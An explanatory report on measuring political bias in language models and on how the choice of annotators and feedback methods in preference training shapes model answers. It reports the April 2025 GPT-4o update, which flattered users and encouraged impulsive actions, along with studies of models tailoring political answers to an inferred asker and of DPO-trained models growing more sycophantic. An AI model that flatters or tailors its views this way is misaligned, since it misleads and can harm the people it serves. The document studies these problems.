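Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the greatest effect. Another OpenAI model graded the answers against OpenAI's own standard, so the results are useful for tracking progress but don't show whether people with different politics would consider the answers fair.

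OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses are not about politics, so this figure would be low even if political answers were biased fairly often. If 3.3 per cent of responses are political, the share Zu found for conversations in WildChat, then up to 0.3 per cent of political responses could show bias, which is still rare but about 30 times the published figure.

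Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of the even-handedness judgments. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time, though two AI graders can agree because they make the same mistakes.

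Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They collected 200 questions about 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts and had five models answer them. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. The next table compares their results with Anthropic's, although nearly all the model versions differ between the two tests.

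| Model family | Even-handedness, 2025 | Approval from the conservative side, 2026 | Approval from the liberal side, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 96% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini | 97% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude | 94–95% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 66% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT | 89% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two tests roughly agree about which families are more balanced, but they measure different things. A low even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours, and people may approve of an answer for its tone or clarity as well as its politics. Grok's balance in the human ratings also reflects fairly low approval from both sides, and it varies by issue. Liberals approved of its answers on abortion more than conservatives did, while the reverse was true on deportation.

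All the other models got more approval from liberals overall. This agrees with an earlier study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, described by Harrison (2025) for the university's business school, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. But on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the models in the 2026 study got more approval from conservatives.

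Stray and colleagues also told GPT 5.4 to write a short paragraph for each side and finish by acknowledging the trade-offs. Approval was then 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, so a single instruction nearly closed the 0.12 gap between the two groups without further training. People on each side gave only slightly higher approval, 0.74 and 0.75, to an answer that argued for their own view. Approval among opponents of legal abortion fell much more, however, when the answer included both sides.

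### Why questionnaires and written answers disagree

The same model can look partisan on a questionnaire and moderate when voting on referendums. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice website, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models leaned left, as in earlier studies. When they voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which suggests caution about change more than a left or right leaning.

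Several features of questionnaires could produce such differences. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that agree-or-disagree questions can pick up a general tendency to agree, so it also collected open-ended answers. Questionnaires also push models to choose. The feedback-tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested declined to answer only 1 or 2 per cent of the survey questions, although developers had encouraged such models not to take sides on contentious issues. A model that picks A or B when it has to may instead explain both positions in a conversation.

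Models may also adapt their answers to who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits partly measure this. In its test, six models answer 587 political questions with no introduction, then with the asker introduced as "a progressive Democrat" or "a conservative Republican". If a model treats a political survey as probably coming from a liberal academic, some of its apparent left lean could be agreement with that person. The preference for agreement in the comparison datasets would then look like a political opinion.

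A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In Barmettler's study, the share of questions that a model answered the same way in different languages ranged from 50 per cent for a Mistral model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. Open-ended answers are closer to normal use but have to be judged, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that automated judges didn't agree reliably on subjective properties of answers. It also cautions that the Political Compass Test was designed mainly for Western politics.

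A questionnaire score and a rating of written answers therefore measure different behaviour. For most users, the written answers matter more. A questionnaire is still useful for comparing two versions of the same model if there is a control.

### Why a finished model doesn't reveal the cause

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show where a leaning came from. The exact solution for preference optimisation makes the difficulty clear. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, one supporting immigration and one opposing it, the odds in the finished model are

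$$\ln\frac{P(\text{support})}{P(\text{oppose})}=a+b+\frac{r_{\text{support}}-r_{\text{oppose}}}{\beta}+c$$

where $a$ is the leaning from pretraining, $b$ is the change from example answers, the fraction is the effect of preference optimisation, and $c$ is the effect of any instructions the company adds when the model is in use. An outside researcher can estimate the total but not the separate terms.

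Suppose a model supports immigration 80 per cent of the time. Its reference model might already have done so, with annotators evenly split. Or the reference model might have been balanced, with annotators preferring the supportive answer just 53.5 per cent of the time, which is enough to produce the same result at β = 0.1. The reference model's leanings and the reward scores aren't independent, because the scores partly reflect the reward model's own pretraining, as Christian and colleagues showed.

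Studies of finished models nevertheless often suggest a cause. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found a left lean on the Political Compass Test in all the models it examined and named their training data as the likely source, partly because the models differed so little from one another. But similar annotator guidelines or example answers copied from the same chatbot could also make models alike. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead links the lean to alignment itself. The nearly equal approval Grok received from both sides counts against a strong version of that claim, at least for current American issues.

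Written rules are another possible cause. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits, such as discussing politics without revealing a liberal or conservative identity. It also adds instructions about even-handedness to conversations on its own platform, and found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. It ran its test on Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' instructions, but on GPT-5 and Gemini without any. So we can't tell from a high score for Claude what the preferences of Anthropic's annotators alone would have produced.

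To separate the causes of a model's leanings, researchers need copies of the model from each stage of training, as in *Value Drifts*, or two models whose training differs in only one way. Companies have these for their own models but rarely publish comparisons. OpenAI did describe a specific change in feedback after an update to GPT-4o went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

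OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

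Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer a reward lead of 0.2 over a flattering one, and that the model initially gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, training would reduce the flattering answer to 12 per cent of responses. If a new signal gives the flattering answer a lead of 0.3, its net lead is 0.1, and training would raise it to 73 per cent. Even a weak new signal can have this effect if it outweighs the old one.

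OpenAI did not say that the ratings alone caused the problem. It published no experiment that removed the new signal and kept the other changes, and said only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI also said that none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

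Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, found it interesting that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings for the first time, and thought using such data was risky. In its first statement, OpenAI had described user ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it isn't clear exactly how the new signal differed from earlier practice.

The episode is the clearest case of feedback apparently changing how a widely used model treats people's beliefs. It is weaker evidence about small preference datasets, because a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own and the ratings came from a product with 500 million weekly users rather than from a few dozen contractors. OpenAI didn't disclose how many ratings it used or how much weight it gave them, and it didn't mention any change in the model's political positions in either statement.

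## How the choice of annotators changes the result

A reward model learns from people's choices without knowing who made them. Suppose annotators come from several groups, and group $g$ makes a share $w_g$ of the comparisons and picks answer A with probability $p_g$. The reward model learns only the pooled preference:

$$p=\sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

Changing the mix of annotators can reverse a model's leaning even if no annotator changes their mind. In an invented example, one group of annotators picks the answer that supports immigration 70 per cent of the time and another picks it 20 per cent of the time. The pooled figure is 60 per cent if the first group makes up 80 per cent of the annotators, and 45 per cent if the groups are equal in size. A small β exaggerates the majority preference, as it did with the 62 per cent preference. At β = 0.1, a model that started without a leaning would give the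 supportive answer 98 per cent of the time with the first mix and 12 per cent with the second.

### Who the annotators have been

The best-known annotators are those who worked on InstructGPT. Ten of the 19 who answered Ouyang and colleagues' survey described themselves as Southeast Asian. About 90 per cent had a university degree, according to Chalkidis. Two years earlier, OpenAI had used a different group to train a model to summarise texts. The 21 labellers who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American, and 62 per cent were women.

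At Anthropic, the way workers were paid affected how much of the preference data each group supplied. Bai and colleagues regularly sent work to about 30 people, half from Upwork and half Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly comparisons. They chose to do more work, and being paid by the task rather than by the hour encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely white.

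Among the American raters who judged the safety of answers from Google's chat model LaMDA, 77 per cent had a college degree and 4 per cent were 65 or older. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that its raters may not fully reflect the people who use the model.

These surveys cover characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity and education, but not political views, so they don't show how many annotators opposed abortion or wanted less immigration. Even this much information is now rare. Chalkidis found no information about the annotators for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that who these workers are is still an open question.

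### Ratings from different groups

The most direct test of whether annotators' identity matters is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), by Ali, Zhao and colleagues. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany answers to questions about gender. Many of the questions were hostile, such as why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A small model without safety training wrote the answers. According to an extended version of the paper, the researchers told the model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality, so that people would see a range of views.

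Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. But the researchers counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so serious disagreement was less common than that.

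Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27 per cent higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher than white participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios, which the extended version lists as 0.82, 1.27 and 1.44, not from differences in average scores. If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity, an odds ratio of 0.82 means a comparable man has a chance of about 45 per cent. Similarly, if a liberal has a 50 per cent chance of giving a high rating for emotional awareness, a comparable conservative has a chance of about 56 per cent.

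The researchers tested 70 such associations, 14 for each kind of rating, and seven were significant. Chance alone would rarely produce so many results this strong, so most of the seven are probably real. Among the other 63, political views had no detectable effect on ratings of toxicity, and living in Germany rather than the United States had no detectable effect on any kind of rating.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among men and among women, and 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that an annotator is a conservative woman would therefore be of little help in predicting how she rates a particular answer.

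*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found even less difference between groups. Ten people judged each scenario by choosing the better of two actions, one of which showed a particular trait. Across about 23,000 judgments, every demographic group chose the action with the trait about equally often. Groups could still have disagreed about individual scenarios in ways that cancelled out, but the result is a reason not to assume that men and women, or old and young people, will differ on every question of behaviour.

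### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.05, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by about the same amount. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035.

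Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Liberals and white participants may have had stricter standards, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference, because DPO learns from which of two answers is better, and marking every answer down doesn't change that. The groups presumably also ranked some answers differently.

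The study can't rule out another explanation. GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness that is closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives'. If so, the model trained on conservatives' ratings could satisfy conservatives and still get a lower score. Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed with 85 per cent of them, but the researchers didn't ask members of each group to rate the models trained on their own group's feedback.

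Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group. The table shows how much toxicity fell, on the same 0-to-1 scale, when they processed the ratings in different ways before training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | 0.198 |
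| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The paper reports that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than taking the majority rating did, and that a five-point scale worked 22 per cent better than a two-point scale. These percentages are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps between groups, which are absolute. In absolute terms, moving from two points to five made a difference of 0.044, about the same as the gaps between groups. Only the handling of disagreement had a clearly larger effect, with a difference of 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority.

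Part of that gap may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, and everyone agreed on roughly 260 of those. Training on so few answers would probably have a weak effect whatever they contained. But the number of ratings can't explain the whole gap, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, taking the majority rating discards the third person's rating, while averaging moves the result towards it. Whether minority ratings affect the result seems to matter more than whether the training data records the disagreement.

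This experiment measured how much toxicity fell, and less toxicity is arguably better. People don't agree on which stances on immigration are better, so the results don't show which method would be fairest for that topic.

### Rankings that depend on who is asked

PRISM examined which of 21 existing models different people would choose. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using a method related to the one Google developed for web pages. An imaginary walker moves from model to model, and is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one in participants' ratings. Each model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The researchers used 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of unguided, value-guided and controversial ones from each of 1,246 participants.

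The ranking of models changed considerably from one group to another. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but fell four places among Americans. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral's small model rose seven places in Africa. These regional results don't isolate differences in taste, because the subject of the conversation also affected the ranking, and people from different places tend to raise different subjects. But taste plays some part, since seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" and still preferred different answers.

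Rankings based on small groups also depend partly on chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped so much that almost any of them could rank first. Some of the regional shifts in ranking may therefore be noise. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Each made far more judgments than a PRISM participant did, which reduces the noise in each person's record but doesn't make the group more representative of other people.

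### One group chooses for everyone

In their next experiment, Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's census-matched British and American samples to test how people fare when others choose a model for them.

1. The researchers drew a group at random and put it in what they call the "seat of power". It might be 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.
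2. The group chose the model to which its members had given the highest average rating.
3. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole sample, and separately how well it suited people who weren't men, weren't white or were under 45. They used these people's average rating of the model and how often they had preferred it to the other models on the screen.
4. They repeated the draw many times, because a different hundred people might choose a different model.

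Smaller groups of annotators were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Drawing annotators from only one part of the population tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the American sample, for example, groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. The mixed groups were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

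Groups of white Americans were an exception. The models they chose suited the population as a whole better on average than those chosen by mixed groups of 100, but suited people who weren't white less well. White people make up most of the sample, so the average mostly reflects their satisfaction, and a group of 100 white people gives a more precise estimate of what most white people like. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that leaving minorities out had improved the product.

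No model suited everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, they preferred it 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The probability that someone would prefer it to all 20 alternatives must be lower.

The groups chose among finished models from 2023, whose answers were limited to about 50 words, and didn't train anything. Training could produce an answer that more people accept than any existing model's answer, or it could amplify the majority's preference until the alternatives disappear.

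### Whether the clicks record preferences

All of this assumes that annotators prefer the answers they choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These respondents seemed to have no settled opinion, but had answered because someone had asked.

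Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What happened | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but must give a rating | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
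| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The task goes wrong or the person doesn't read the answer | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Real but unsettled view | The person cares about the question but hasn't made up their mind | An answer agreeing that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

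These counts cover only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so 57 per cent is not the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. In a wider search of 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (20 per cent). The sorting also depended on the researchers' own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so all the inconsistent ratings of greetings were almost automatically classed as non-attitudes.

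PRISM's design suggests a less worrying explanation for some of the cases. Participants rated up to four answers side by side, and the same greeting might look excellent next to three bad replies and ordinary next to three good ones. Its score could then change a lot even if the order of the answers stayed the same, and training on preference pairs uses only the order.

Ratings can also change with a prompt's wording. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words. For these prompts, one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

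The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that such errors don't cancel out. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings can't go much higher, so the stricter annotators may not be the more thoughtful ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They also couldn't use people's backgrounds, politics or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by selecting annotators by those traits.

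Annotators probably do have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better than another, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree. They also accept that inconsistent choices can be informative. Someone who would pick answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. But a single choice of A looks the same in the data whether it came from that person or from someone with no view who happened to click on it.

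Repeating questions can't reveal every problem either. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Each can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values when they actually read the instructions differently.

On contested topics, people are more likely to have firm views about the subject than about how a chatbot should handle it. An annotator can be sure that abortion is wrong but never have considered whether a model should say so, stay neutral or present both sides. Comparing responses requires a judgment about how the model should handle the topic, so the annotator's choice may depend on what they happened to notice.

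### What pooling leaves out

Groups with opposed views can produce a nearly even split when their preferences are pooled. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49 per cent supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48 per cent supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73 per cent of Malays supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of people from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model trained on all their choices would score the two positions about equally. If the developer then hired a few more annotators from one region, the model would favour the position most common in that region.

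*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey and reports a small study in Malaysia. The 20 participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable instead of picking a winner, and three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard an answer most of the judges accepted. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak included.

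The 79 per cent figure is about what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people find many answers acceptable, which forced choices conceal. The evidence that different cultural views lie behind their judgments comes instead from participants' written reasons, some of which referred to local or cultural considerations.

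### Learning each person's preferences

One way to avoid a single pooled preference is to learn a separate one for each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with the people it was meant to serve. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries came back and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
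- the same model after DPO on the pooled PRISM preferences
- the same model after DPO that also learned each participant's preferences
- a Llama model whose instructions described the participant

The personalised version of DPO gives each participant a short code and places it in front of the prompt. The code is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the model, so the same question can get a different answer for each person. Participants preferred both DPO models to the ordinary model and to the one with a description, but the personalised model was only slightly better than the model trained on everyone's preferences together.

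The gain from personalisation may have been small for several reasons. Each participant had supplied only about six conversations two years earlier, and PRISM's candidate answers differ more in style than in values, so there may have been little to learn about individuals. If people's ratings are as unstable as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, even a perfect record of them would be a poor guide to what those people want later. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can also adapt a little without knowing who is asking, because different people ask different questions. The small gain is an average over several kinds of conversation, so it doesn't measure how much personalisation would help someone whose views on abortion are in a minority.

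The DPO models also became more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in a session of less than an hour, but might not want them over months. A broader group of annotators doesn't solve that problem, since the pooled model learned from people in dozens of countries and developed these traits too.

Developers can't yet replace a broad group of people with simulated ones either. When the researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, it ranked the four models roughly correctly overall. But it predicted individual choices much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow, and the simulated people were far more alike than the real ones.

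### Scores that keep the disagreement

Other methods change the reward model to record how divided people are. The simplest replaces the majority's choice with the share of annotators who chose each answer. If six out of ten prefer an answer, the label is 0.6 instead of 1, so a narrow majority no longer looks unanimous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that a split vote still only narrows the gap between the two answers' scores, so the model doesn't record the disagreement itself.

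A Gaussian reward model instead gives each answer a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of two answers vary independently, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An answer that everyone finds acceptable gets a narrow curve, and one that some people love and others hate gets a wide one. But comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the model needs some other information to tell strong disagreement from weak preference. The paper's own method did better than its rivals on four datasets in which annotators' preferences diverged, both at predicting preferences and when the researchers used it to train chat models.

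Even a wide bell curve peaks in the middle, where few annotators' ratings may fall. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can produce a curve of any shape, including one with a separate peak for each camp. In tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset that keeps several annotators' ratings for each answer, curves with more than one peak appeared more often where annotators disagreed more. The model had learned to predict when an answer would divide people, which an ordinary reward model's output cannot show.

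None of these tests focused on political questions. A chat model also has to give one answer to each user who asks about immigration, even when annotators are divided. When their ratings have two peaks, developers can train the model to give the answer with the higher average rating, the answer that the fewest people strongly dislike, or different answers to different people. They can't choose among these options from the ratings alone.

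## Who should decide what models say on contested topics

When annotators disagree, a company still has to decide what role they should play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, which Coyne calls extension. They may supply evidence the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so their choice counts because they represent the public.

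The difference matters most when the annotators and the company disagree. Under the extension model, the company can overrule the annotators. Under the evidence model, their disagreement is a reason for the company to reconsider its view. Under the authority model, the company should train the language model as the annotators decided, even if it still thinks they were wrong.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
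|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
| How to treat disagreement | As error | Usually as error | As part of the result | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

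Coyne argues that a company can't select annotators because they agree with it and also claim that they speak for the public.

### Should a model give its view on abortion?

Suppose a user asks a model whether abortion should be legal, and 62 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that sets out the arguments without taking a side.

Under extension, the company has already decided what the model should say. If its policy is to stay neutral, the other 38 per cent have made mistakes, and the company can retrain or drop them. It's then clear who is responsible for the result, but a few employees have decided for everyone, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism.

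The evidence model works well when there is something to find out. Coyne refers to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each of $n$ annotators (an odd number) is independently right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 41 annotators are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 10 per cent of the time. A company can check whether its annotators are usually right about medication doses, but not about the abortion question, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Coyne concludes that the evidence model doesn't suit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the answer.

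Annotators can still provide evidence about public opinion. A good sample could show that 62 per cent of people want a neutral answer, but the company would have to decide whether to follow that majority. Training with a small β would also exaggerate the majority's preference.

Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, with annotators acting as a "mini-legislature". The size of the group then matters. If the public splits 62 to 38 on a question, a random group of 40 people, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, has roughly an 8 per cent chance of splitting evenly or favouring the minority's answer. With 1,000 people, that chance is negligible.

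A large sample doesn't make majority rule fair, though. Coyne notes that losing a vote is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and sometimes win. Someone in the minority on abortion may also be in the minority on assisted dying and embryo research, and so lose every time. It also isn't obvious which public should vote. An American sample has no clear standing to decide what a model tells users in Ireland or the Philippines, where the law and public opinion are different.

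Coyne's own example, whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, is less convincing. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but would leave the choice to the public because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then vote to withhold a true answer, which seems much harder to defend than voting to withhold an opinion on abortion. Coyne does say that people with this kind of authority needn't have unlimited discretion, so a company could exclude plain facts from the vote.

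Coyne's main proposal makes that easier. A company would split the judgment into parts and collect each part differently, instead of asking annotators which answer is better overall. For the abortion question, people with medical knowledge could check claims about health risks, the company could choose the tone, and a representative panel could decide whether the model gives a view. This would cost more than current practice. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh the parts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that the same three options apply to that decision.

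### What companies have told annotators

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they hired labellers using a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement. But one of their general instructions was to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to use. A labeller judging an answer about abortion could have applied OpenAI's policy, their own conscience or a guess at what most people would accept. Coyne calls this fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

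In Anthropic's 2022 project, by contrast, Bai and colleagues largely let their workers decide what "helpful" meant. They also didn't screen the workers for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne therefore classifies the project as one that treats workers' answers as evidence. That is debatable, because the researchers said they were testing training techniques, not trying to find out what harmlessness is. They also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which mixed their own judgment into the workers' answers.

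Coyne is more worried about companies that describe the process misleadingly. A company might say that experts or the public made a decision when it had selected and corrected the annotators itself. People who had little control over a harmful answer would then seem responsible for it instead of the company.

### The published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish the rules they want their models to follow. These rules can affect training without any annotator reading them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data. When a model writes or judges training data, the result depends less on the choice of annotators and more on how the rules are worded and how the model interprets them.

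OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. The "red-line principles", OpenAI's firmest public commitments, hadn't changed.

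One of those commitments concerns political answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company will never use system messages (instructions it adds to conversations) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Objectivity is also a default that users and outside developers can override, but only with an explicit instruction. For example, a user can get a speech against abortion by asking for one, but merely mentioning going to church shouldn't change the account of the debate that a user gets. If models followed this rule reliably, they wouldn't adapt their political answers to who seems to be asking.

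Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for Claude, that by default Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". It should give balanced information, use neutral terms where possible, and generally avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits, so a campaign group could presumably have a version that argues its side.

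That paragraph doesn't mention abortion, but a list of character traits that Anthropic has used in training does. It names abortion rights, gun control and immigration among the topics on which Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives instead of offering opinions.

Written rules still leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of its Spec's rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readers or models could take that rule to favour different answers to the same prompt.

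Training a model on a rule can also teach it something other than the rule. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A strict rule against discussing abortion could similarly make a model evasive on other subjects. Partly because of this risk, they explain most rules and rely on the model's judgment where they can, but they acknowledge that judgment is harder to predict and check.

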